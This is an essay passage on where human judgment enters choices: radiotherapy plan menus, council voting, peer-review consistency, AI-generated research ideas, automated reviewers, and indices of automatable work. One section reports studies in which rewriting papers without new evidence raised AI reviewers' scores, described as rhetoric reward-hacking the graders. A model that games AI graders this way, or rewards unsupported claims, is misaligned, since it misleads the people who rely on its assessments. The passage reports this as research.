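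Separate objectives also make a result easier to question. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. If the robot has a single score, its owner can learn only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. If it has separate objectives, she can learn that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the dog 0.5 percent more likely. She can then object that the estimate is wrong, or that she would have accepted the risk to the dog.

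Still, deciding first works well when people know what they want. Hayes and colleagues give the example of goods on an open market, where prices supply the weights. *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (Craft, 2013) reviews two methods of this kind for radiotherapy, goal programming and prioritised optimisation. It also reviews a different method that lets clinicians explore the frontier after the software has computed it.

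People can also state preferences during the search. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) describes interactive methods in which a person reacts to some options and the program uses those reactions to generate the next ones.

### Choosing a radiotherapy plan

A radiotherapy plan must deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing the organs around it. In conventional planning, a specialist called a dosimetrist sets weights, looks at the resulting dose and tries again. With a menu, the software computes a set of plans with different emphases. The clinician then moves a slider for each objective, such as the dose to the spinal cord, and the software blends the computed plans and redraws the dose immediately. Blending also avoids much of the trouble with plan B, because a machine can deliver a mixture of two radiation plans.

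Menus seem to save a lot of work. In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment* (Kierkels, Visser and colleagues, 2015), three novices used a menu to plan treatments for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. They averaged 43 minutes per plan, compared with about 205 minutes for experienced planners using conventional software. *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 37 minutes of active work with a menu and 91 without, for 30 patients with stomach cancer. In both studies, different people made the two sets of plans, so the menu may not account for all of the savings.

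The evidence on quality is more mixed. The menu plans in He and colleagues' study gave lower doses to most organs but a slightly less even dose to the target. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*, Wala, Craft and colleagues asked two oncologists to compare plans without knowing how each was made, and both rated all nine menu plans above the clinically approved ones. The two oncologists in Kierkels and colleagues' study gave novices' menu plans and experts' conventional plans similar ratings, but preferred the conventional plan in 60 percent of direct comparisons, which is still a good result for novices.

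### What gets onto the menu

A person can look over the whole frontier when there are two objectives, but it grows quickly with more. Suppose 1,000 plans have random, independent scores on every objective. On average, about 7 would be on the frontier with two objectives, 29 with three, 157 with five and 765 with ten. Real objectives aren't independent, but the more there are, the harder it is for one plan to do at least as well as another on all of them. So when there are many objectives, someone or something has to choose which plans people see.

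Chance can affect which plans appear on the menu. Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025), in *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, used software that represents the frontier with three plans per objective plus one, or 46 plans for their 15 throat cancer objectives. They generated the menu ten times for the same patient with the same settings. Seven of the ten menus offered a way to keep two of the swallowing muscles within their dose limit. A clinician who saw one of the other three would have thought the limit was out of reach.

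A formula can narrow the choice further. *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (2023) covers formulas for cases where nobody has stated a preference, and calls them consistent, objective and impartial. One of them picks the plan closest to the *utopia point*, an imaginary plan with the best available value on every objective. For the three transit plans, this point is £2 million and 30 minutes. C is 4 units away, B about 20 and A 30, so the formula picks C. But if the city measures journeys in hours instead of minutes, A is only 0.5 units away and C is still 4, so the formula picks A.

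The obvious fix is to rescale cost and time so that each runs from 0 for the best plan to 1 for the worst. A and C then tie. If someone adds a plan that costs £20 million and takes 29 minutes, C wins again, because its extra cost is now a smaller share of the range. The formula is consistent, but its answer depends on which other plans are in the list and on the units, and choosing the units amounts to choosing weights.

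People's choice of objectives also determines which plans the program discards. Suppose plan D, which C dominates, is the only one with a bus to the hospital. If nobody made access to the hospital an objective, the program removes D, and the person choosing from the menu never learns about it. In Kierkels and colleagues' study, the predicted risk of a dry mouth fell from 27 to 19 percent with the menu, but the predicted risk of swallowing problems didn't improve. The researchers had expected this, because none of their objectives covered the structures involved in swallowing.

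### How the display affects the choice

How good a plan looks can depend on which other plans are offered. If A is the only alternative, C looks expensive because it costs three times as much. Adding B can make C look better, because C saves 20 minutes compared with B for only £1 million more. A city might therefore choose C because B was offered, even if nobody wanted B.

The wording of options also affects what people choose. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues gave people the same statistics about surgery and radiation for lung cancer, either as chances of surviving or as chances of dying. Surgery was more popular when people saw the chances of surviving, among physicians as well as patients. Whoever designs a menu has to pick a wording, an order and a starting position for each slider.

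*Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) tested whether physicians still liked the radiotherapy plans they had chosen with sliders. Two weeks after choosing, the physicians compared their plans for 22 patients with the plans those patients had actually received, which dosimetrists had also chosen from a menu. Without knowing which plan was which, the physicians preferred the dosimetrists' plan for 12 patients and their own for 5, and had no preference for the other 5.

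This is weak evidence that their preferences were unstable. The differences were not statistically significant, and a second physician who compared the ten pairs of prostate plans leaned the other way, 5 to 3. The menus also differed, because dosimetrists could tailor theirs to each patient while the physicians used standard templates. But the result raises the possibility that people choose differently when they move sliders than when they compare two finished plans.

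*A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* reports that physicians also vary appreciably in how they use the sliders, depending on their experience. The patient may have a part in the choice too. Howard and colleagues suggest that a menu could help oncologists discuss tradeoffs with patients, who may care more about being able to swallow than their doctors assume.

### When several people have to choose

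Suppose three councillors rank the transit plans as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed, who wants to spend as little as possible | A | B | C |
| Brown, who likes a moderate budget but finds hour-long journeys useless | B | C | A |
| Clarke, who wants a fast network or else a cheap one | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore can't rank the plans, and the winner depends on the order of the votes. If the council first votes between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, A wins overall, and if it starts with A and C, B wins overall.

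In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule can't fully solve this problem. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two, so adding or removing a third changes nothing.
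- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

There are ways around Arrow's theorem, but each requires a further assumption or judgment. Majority voting would give the three councillors a consistent ranking if they all preferred plans closer in cost to their own favourite, but Clarke ranks the middle-cost plan last. The council could also have members rate each plan from 0 to 10 and add up the ratings, since the theorem applies only to rankings, but somebody would then have to decide whether Ahmed's 8 means the same as Clarke's.

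A program can apply any of these voting rules, but the council can't learn which one to use by computing a better frontier. With the three rankings above, the result can depend on that choice.

### Smaller menus and fewer choices

One way to handle the problem of size is to show a few very different plans and let people ask for more like the one they prefer. Some methods look for a *knee*, a point where the frontier bends sharply because further gains on one objective start to require much larger losses on another. How sharp the bend looks also depends on the units. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023) surveys other aids, including visualisations, data mining of the options, and newer work on explanations and on ethical questions such as fair distribution. A menu could also include plans that narrowly missed the frontier, so that someone might notice the hospital bus on plan D.

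Hayes and colleagues describe an interactive search that asks a person to compare options and builds a statistical model of her preferences from the answers. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining plans, ten questions would be enough to choose one from a menu of 1,000. However, a program that predicts which plan a person will prefer contains a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, whereas a program that only computes the frontier does not need one.

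People also need time to choose. Howard and colleagues spent 40 minutes per patient generating and exploring the menu, and say their hospital could not do this for everyone. Faster computing may help. In *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans*, da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues (2026) aim to compute hundreds of plans quickly enough for a planner to explore them while the patient waits.

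Some hospitals shorten the process by having software choose the plan. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a program at the University of Maryland, described in *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool*. It computes a frontier for each patient, then selects the plan that gives every objective equal emphasis. It produces a prostate plan in about 10 minutes. In a trial with 41 patients, dosimetrists typically spent another 10 minutes improving each plan, and physicians approved the results.

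The tool works well, but equal emphasis is itself a set of weights. If the template had two objectives for the rectum and one for the bladder, the rectum would count twice. *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* describes a more deliberate approach, in which people use the sliders to calibrate an automated planner. They still choose the tradeoffs, but they do so before most patients' data reaches the software.

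People who have time to use a menu thus decide how to trade off the objectives on the sliders and whether to accept the resulting plan. They don't notice the judgments someone has already made in choosing the objectives, measures, units, filter and default. Designers could test how much those choices matter by changing one at a time, such as the starting position of the sliders, and checking whether clinicians end up with different plans for the same patient.

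## Judging which research ideas matter

Researchers deciding what to study next cannot measure the value of an idea in advance, because it depends on results that nobody has yet and on what other people later do with them. Science relies on experts to judge ideas anyway, so the standard for a machine is how well those experts do it.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested its reviewers. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, as the conference's chairs, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, in which the committees didn't know that any paper had a duplicate.

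| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected share if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | About half | About half |

The random figures assume that each committee accepts a share p of the papers by lottery. The two committees then disagree on a share 2p(1 − p), which is 35.1 percent when p is 0.227. The real committees agreed more often. In 2021 both accepted 99 of the same papers, while a lottery would have produced about 45 matches. They agreed least about which papers were best. That year one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a special mention and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

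Some of this disagreement is harmless. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, in 48 percent of the answers they said the paper was borderline. But in a related survey, even co-authors, who know the work intimately, disagreed roughly a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better when they ranked them.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a reviewer's score is personal opinion. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general harshness (0.24), and the reviewer's own view of that paper (1.27). Once harshness is removed, about half of the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers don't share. Adding reviewers averages out some of this opinion, but Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistent decisions can still be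 wrong. For example, two committees would agree perfectly if they both accepted the papers with the longest reference lists.

### What citations can and can't confirm

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked the reviewers' judgment by comparing their scores with each paper's citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale), which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

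The result for accepted papers understates the reviewers' ability. All of those papers had scored well, so the scores had little room to distinguish them, just as height is a poor guide to who is the best player on a professional basketball team. But reviewers also separately judged whether each paper might have a major impact, and those judgments had a correlation of only 0.16 with citations. The reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly, at 0.25, perhaps because reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which other researchers also cite more. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

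Citations are a weak standard, however. They arrive years too late to help anyone choose a project, and they don't measure use in industry or public policy. A paper can be cited often because it supplies a useful dataset or makes a well-known mistake. Researchers can also raise their own counts by citing themselves and their friends, or by working on fashionable topics. Acceptance at a major conference also brings a paper readers, so the reviewers' decision affects the citation count that is supposed to test that decision.

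### Rating ideas before and after the work

Judging a research idea before anyone has tried it is harder than judging a finished paper, as conference reviewers do, and two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford show the difficulty. In one, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas and to rate ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The raters judged the model's ideas more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

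Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the machine-generated ones. Each researcher received a randomly assigned idea within a preferred topic, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Another group of experts rated the papers on a scale of 1 to 10, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

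| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The machine's ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures but ended up lower on all of them. With only 43 projects, the final differences are too small to show that the human ideas were better. But scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more on every measure, so at least part of their early lead was not real.

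The main difference behind the fall was that raters judging ideas on paper had to guess whether a method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". After the experiments, raters could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked a fair comparison. The people carrying out the ideas didn't cause the fall by altering them, since they changed only details such as datasets. Six of the machine's ideas lost an expensive study with human participants, but leaving those six out didn't change the result.

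The way the machine produced its ideas may also have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the machine generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. A tournament judged on descriptions favors ideas that read well, so some of the winners' advantage should disappear when somebody tries the ideas.

For individual ideas, the correlation between overall ratings before and after was −0.09 for the machine's and 0.16 for the humans'. This doesn't prove that ratings on paper are worthless, because with about 20 ideas in each group, either number could easily be off by 0.2, and even the two NeurIPS committees, scoring the same finished papers, reached a correlation of only 0.55. Still, a funder who had relied on the early ratings would have favoured the machine's ideas and got no better papers. All the ideas concerned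 ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the machine's share, so newer systems or other fields might give different results.

### Automated reviewers

Human reviewers agree so little with each other that a machine doesn't need to be very good to match them. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared language models with human reviewers on 504 papers submitted to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. It measured how close each reviewer's score, human or model, came to the average score from the submission's other human reviewers, with 1 meaning identical. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.88, compared with 0.84 for a typical human reviewer.

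This measure favours caution, because a program could do well on it by giving every paper the same middling score. A better test is whether the model can tell accepted papers from rejected ones. Given one of each at random, Claude would score the accepted paper higher about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Results also vary by model. On 50 ICLR papers in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), one model's scores correlated with the human average at 0.62 and another's at about zero.

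Models have more trouble distinguishing the best papers from merely good ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) used 300 ICLR papers, divided equally among talks, posters and rejections. Only the human ratings distinguished talks from posters. The comparison is a little unfair, since the conference used the human ratings to make those decisions, and the NeurIPS committees could hardly agree on such papers either. But the result is consistent with research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), which found that language models give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with experts.

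An author can also raise the score an AI reviewer gives without improving the research. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) had language models rewrite 60 ICLR papers without new experiments. The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, although many of the additions were interpretations that the experiments didn't support. Reviewers should give some weight to presentation because clarity is part of what makes a paper good, as *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) points out. But the rewritten papers also earned credit for claims without evidence, which is a problem in addition to the familiar biases of language-model graders.

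### Papers by machines

Developers have also sent machine-written papers to human reviewers. AI Scientist-v2, a system from Sakana AI, generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Three of its papers went to an ICLR workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold before the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed to do. The company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi got into the main programme of a language-processing conference, with people helping to prepare the manuscript and answer reviewers.

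Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that such acceptances say little, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. The NeurIPS figures show how large this effect could be. In 2021, a paper that one committee had rejected had a 14.9 percent chance of getting past the other. Ten such papers would have an 80 percent chance of producing at least one acceptance. (Sakana's result is more informative than most because the number of attempts is public.)

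Kirgis and colleagues therefore used a different method, giving an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data has changed in ways that make a model unreliable. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented processors. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference paper.

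The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistics, a deadline extension and a request to make the writing clearer. The authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but within ten hours they gave up the most ambitious ones because of results on small or artificial datasets. They then defended narrower and narrower claims. One author objected that the agents had concluded no signal could work after only a few had failed.

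Criticism from AI reviewers didn't fix either project. The agents sent them drafts, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the authors later found. But the reviews listed serious faults among minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Neither agent started again, although both finished with more than half of their money unspent. The reviewers were right never to recommend acceptance in the agents' own review rounds, but we can't tell from two bad papers whether they would have recognised a good one.

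Two papers are a small sample, and the authors, who knew a machine had written them, may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team already doubted that AI would soon take over AI research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems, and the team plans more tests with newer models. Still, running experiments was no longer the obstacle for the systems tested. They lacked a sense of which results would be worth publishing.

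### Training a model to predict citations

If researchers' behaviour reveals what they value, a model might learn from it to judge which ideas matter. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year, one with significantly more citations than the other. A model read the titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and earned a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper.

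After training, the larger model picked the more-cited paper in 82.7 percent of test pairs, up from 69.7 percent. It did just as well on papers from 2025, after the period its training pairs covered, so it hadn't simply memorised famous titles. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent on the first test without this training. However, the pairs leave out close calls, and a model can do well by recognising popular topics. In one example, the model chose a paper on training algorithms partly because it predicted that interest in such algorithms would last. That is a sensible basis for predicting citations, but it doesn't depend on whether the paper's idea is good.

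Tong and colleagues then used this judge to train a second model that proposes research ideas. The second model writes several ideas in response to a paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They report that the resulting ideas were judged to have higher potential than those of untrained models. But the ideas were rated without being carried out, and Si and colleagues found that a difference in such ratings can disappear once researchers carry out the ideas.

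### Parallax, Neptune and Vulcan

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that no quick reward could teach a machine to make the largest discoveries, because scientists have often needed decades or centuries to recognise them. For example, when Aristarchus proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun, ancient critics objected that nobody could see nearby stars shift against distant ones over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. The shift was too small for them to see, and Friedrich Bessel first measured it in 1838.

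Astronomers had accepted the moving Earth long before that, and Patel asks what justified them. He says that Copernicus's system of 1543 predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's and wasn't simpler. A reward for accurate predictions would therefore have favoured Ptolemy's system at the time. Copernicus's system did explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and it implied that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which Galileo saw in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's rival system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the planets circle the Sun, did both as well.

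In two later cases, astronomers tried to explain an unexpected orbit by proposing an unknown planet, and they were right only once. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, so Urbain Le Verrier calculated where a planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 observers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit turned by 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicted. Astronomers proposed a planet called Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. Patel argues that nobody could have known beforehand which problem called for a new planet and which for a new theory. He concludes that science needs many people who stubbornly pursue different programmes, and that a society of AI scientists would need the same variety.

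Patel's examples show that some checks are very slow, but parallax and the existence of Vulcan were always matters of fact. Astronomers had to judge how long to keep looking before trying something else. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study faced a small version of that decision and gave up on their best ideas too early. Patel's examples are also revolutions, and much valuable research is less dramatic. Once Le Verrier had calculated where Neptune should be, for example, checking his prediction required only a telescope.

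### True, and worth asking

Mathematics has even quicker checks. Someone can pose a problem years in advance, and a proof settles it. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems and offered money for solutions to some of them, and Epoch AI's FrontierMath has a set based on his problems. A solution can't depend on a leaked answer if nobody has found an answer yet. Nobody has to decide afterwards whether the problem was interesting enough to count, because it was already on the list.

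Erdős chose the problems on his list, so a machine that solved them all would show that it can answer questions a great mathematician thought worth asking, but not that it can come up with such questions itself. Some of the problems may also have stayed open only because few people tried them. Similarly, OpenAI's model produced its 722 manuscripts from problems the company gave it. A proof checker could in principle confirm every correct theorem in them, but it couldn't determine which ones are most worth a mathematician's time.

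Whether a claim is true doesn't determine whether the question was worth asking. Any computer can produce endless correct sums of 200-digit numbers that nobody needs. Astronomers were wrong that a planet called Vulcan was disturbing Mercury's orbit, but the orbit was well worth investigating. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine, at about 35.5, didn't fit, and his followers spent decades looking for impurities. Almost a century later, scientists realised that such measurements were averages over atoms of different weights, called isotopes. Prout's claim was false as he stated it, but the pattern he had noticed was real.

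Whether a research question is worth asking depends partly on facts that a machine could learn to predict, such as whether a theorem will help to prove others. It also depends on what people want from research. Two funders could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to fund a treatment for a rare disease or a better theory of black holes.

### A forecast that could show judgment

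To test whether a machine can judge importance, researchers could give it and a panel of experts pairs of new papers on a fixed date and ask both to predict which paper in each pair will matter more in 15 years. The papers in a pair should have equally popular topics and equally famous authors, so that neither side can win by favouring popularity or fame. The researchers would keep the predictions secret, since a funder who saw them might support the chosen ideas and help make the predictions come true.

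They would also have to define "matter" in advance, and citations alone wouldn't be an adequate measure. They could record whether later results depend on the paper and whether anyone outside research uses it. They could also have a future panel judge which paper contributed more, without seeing the predictions. The test would need to be large. If the machine were right on 60 percent of pairs and the experts on 55 percent, reliably detecting the difference would take about 1,500 pairs per side.

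A quicker version would have a model trained only on text from before 2015 rank the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2014, whose influence is already visible. Human reviewers are a weak baseline there, but it is difficult to guarantee that the training data contains no trace of later events.

Published papers provide no evidence about questions that nobody pursued. A test could include such questions by having the machine and the experts each propose some, then having researchers work on a random selection from both lists without knowing who proposed which. The design would follow Si and colleagues' study but add years of follow-up. If the machine's questions led to more citations but the future panel preferred the experts' questions, the machine would have learned what researchers cite, which Tong and colleagues' judge can already predict fairly well.

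## How much useful work depends on human judgment

Transit plans, medical advice and research questions all need human judgment at some point, but these examples don't show how common such work is. No study appears to have directly measured what share of useful work depends on human judgment. The closest studies measure how easily AI could learn the tasks in each occupation, or how experts rate AI's work on some of them. Economists have also modelled what happens when work becomes cheap to produce but stays expensive to check.

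### An index of what AI can learn

According to verifier's law, AI learns a task more easily if someone can check the results, so an index of learnable tasks should contain some information about checking. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) built such an index for the United States from O*NET, a government database of 17,951 tasks across 894 occupations. A language model first classified each task by whether it requires a human body. Of the 17,893 tasks with valid scores, 43.9 percent were classified as requiring one and scored zero.

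The model scored each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, where 10 is ideal for reinforcement learning:

- *Verification*: whether a program can check the result, or only experts who may disagree.
- *Simulability*: how cheaply software can imitate the setting.
- *Observability*: how much of the relevant information exists in digital form.
- *Variability*: how much the task changes from one occasion to the next.
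- *Decision depth*: how many decisions build on earlier ones.
- *Feedback*: how often and how precisely the system learns how well it is doing.
- *Tool access*: how easily a program can operate the tools.
- *Tangibility*: whether the task leaves a product that someone can grade.

The task's score is then

(mean of the eight scores − 1) / 9 × 100

A task with 5 on every dimension scores 44. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, with more weight on the important ones. Data entry keyers score highest, at 76. Among broad groups, computer and mathematical occupations lead with 56.1 and construction comes last with 7.6. By seniority, executives score lowest, at 34.2, compared with 42.9 for mid-level workers. (Everyone in an occupation gets the same score, so this reflects which occupations executives belong to, not how their work differs from their colleagues'.)

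Among the tasks that passed the gate, variability had the lowest average score (4.4), followed by verification (5.2). Tool access and tangibility both averaged 6.6. The median verification score was 5, and at least a quarter of the tasks scored 3 or less.

### Why the index doesn't give the share

Half of the tasks score 5 or less on verification, but that share does not measure how much non-physical work depends on human judgment. The model was instructed to give credit for rubrics and AI graders, including methods that might plausibly arrive within five years, and to treat subjective tasks as feasible if someone can break them into verifiable criteria. A task can therefore score well even if people must write the rubric and the rubric misses much of what they want.

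A low verification score doesn't prove that a task needs a human judge, because the lowest scores describe tasks on which experts disagree, and experts can disagree about facts. The zeros for physical tasks are unrelated to judgment. Human dishwashers, for example, score zero because their work is manual, even though a clean plate is easy to recognise.

Because the overall score is an average, a task can score high even when it is hard to verify. A task with 1 for verification and 10 for everything else would score 87.5, higher than data entry. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task nobody can verify is no more suitable than a task nobody can simulate. That seems a better argument for giving a task a low total whenever any one of its scores is very low. Such lopsided tasks are probably rare, since a single common factor accounts for 69 percent of the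 variation in the eight scores. Still, mental health counsellors score slightly above the median occupation, even though the outcome of psychotherapy is the paper's example of contested professional judgment.

Language models did all the scoring. Two other models ranked the occupations almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97, but one of them gave the tasks that passed the gate an average score of 59.6, compared with 52.0 from the main model. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the scores themselves, which are needed to estimate the share. All three models could also share a mistaken idea of what a job involves. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared the index with the automation that employers adopt.

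A comparison with an older index suggests where human judgment is needed. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model, sometimes with extra software, could halve the time a task takes. The two indices have a correlation of 0.91 across all tasks, but only 0.38 without the physical ones. Much of the remaining disagreement concerns research, engineering and writing. Editors, for instance, score high on saving time and low on learnability, because an editor can use a model's draft even though no one has a test for good editing.

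### Experts as graders in 44 occupations

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared AI with professionals on real work tasks. They chose nine large sectors of the American economy and 44 occupations within them that are mostly digital and either pay well or employ many people, such as lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Examples include writing a legal brief or a care plan, and most tasks come with files to work from.

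Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a person's without being told which was which. Patwardhan and colleagues used human graders because these tasks were too complex to grade automatically with confidence. The graders often considered structure, style and relevance as well as correctness.

The team also trained a language model to predict the experts' choices on a public subset of 220 tasks. If the expert's verdict H and the automatic grader's verdict A are each 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the person's and 0.5 for a tie, their agreement on one comparison is

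1 − |H − A|

The automatic grader averaged 66 percent agreement with experts, and experts averaged 71 percent with each other. The gap is small, but a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50 percent. Experts agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's, so some of their disagreement probably comes from comparing work of similar quality. The grader, itself based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts about the strongest OpenAI models. OpenAI said in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that the grader was not yet reliable enough to replace experts.

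Models have improved quickly on these tasks. In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. The 2026 conference presentation of *GDPval* put the top model at roughly 74 percent, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 leads an outside version, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, with a rating of 1866, but two others are within ten points, well inside the margin of error. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the judges in that version are language models, so the ratings don't show how often a professional would prefer the work.

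Models can do well on professional work that has no automatic check, as these scores show, but the scores don't measure how much of that work could have had one. Experts graded whole deliverables, including parts a program could have verified, such as the arithmetic in an accountant's spreadsheet. But the tasks leave out work that relies heavily on tacit knowledge or on talking to people, where judgment may matter more.

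The task writers had also set the goal in advance. Graders considered 89 percent of the tasks well specified, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed some context. As OpenAI points out, a lawyer might have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right document to write.

### When checking costs more than the work

Even if the share of tasks that need a human judge stays the same, judging could take up more of people's working time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making tasks cheaper to automate, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the results can fall. They call the growing difference between what machines can do and what people can afford to check the *measurability gap*.

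Tasks in GDPval's public subset take a professional about 9.5 hours on average, and an expert needs a little over an hour to compare two completed versions of a task. If a professional does the work and someone else spends an hour checking it, checking takes about a tenth of the total time. OpenAI estimated that models were roughly 100 times faster than professionals, which would cut the work to about six minutes. Checking would then take over 90 percent of the total, and making the model another ten times faster would save only about five more minutes.

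Catalini and colleagues sort work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

They worry most about the runaway risk zone, where a company gains by using work that nobody has checked, while other people bear much of the harm if it is wrong. They also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink, because machines take over the routine tasks that teach junior staff to judge work, and senior staff turn their expertise into training data.

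The argument assumes that checking will continue to take a lot of human effort. In some fields it now takes much less, since a proof checker can confirm a new version of a program without taking up anyone's time. Catalini and colleagues want society to invest in better verification, but they warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both miss the same errors. The rubric experiments, in which a grader's scores kept rising as the answers got worse, support that warning.

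Catalini and colleagues' model helps predict where people will spend their time, but it doesn't measure how many tasks lack a criterion. For example, a drug trial is expensive to run, but people can state in advance which outcomes it should count.

According to Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-driven automation* (2026) describes a feedback loop. Tasks with verifiable results and frequent rewards generate more useful training data. The data improves the algorithm, which leads to more output and still more data. If this is right, a small difference in how easily people can check two tasks could grow into a large difference in how much of each machines do. People would be left with the tasks that are harder to check, including those that depend on judgment.

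### Counting the share in one planning office

Even with perfect information about every task, we would still have to choose how to count the work that depends on human judgment. This example uses invented numbers for an imaginary transit planning office whose staff work 100 hours a week in total. The harm column gives the passenger-hours lost, in thousands, if someone does the task badly.

| Task | Hours | Pay per hour | Harm | Where a person must judge, besides the goal |
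|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count passengers from ticket data | 40 | £20 | 5 | Nowhere |
| Check timetables for clashes | 25 | £20 | 20 | Nowhere |
| Forecast ridership | 15 | £30 | 15 | Acceptance |
| Write notices for passengers | 12 | £30 | 5 | Criterion, grading, acceptance |
| Recommend a network | 8 | £60 | 55 | Criterion, acceptance |

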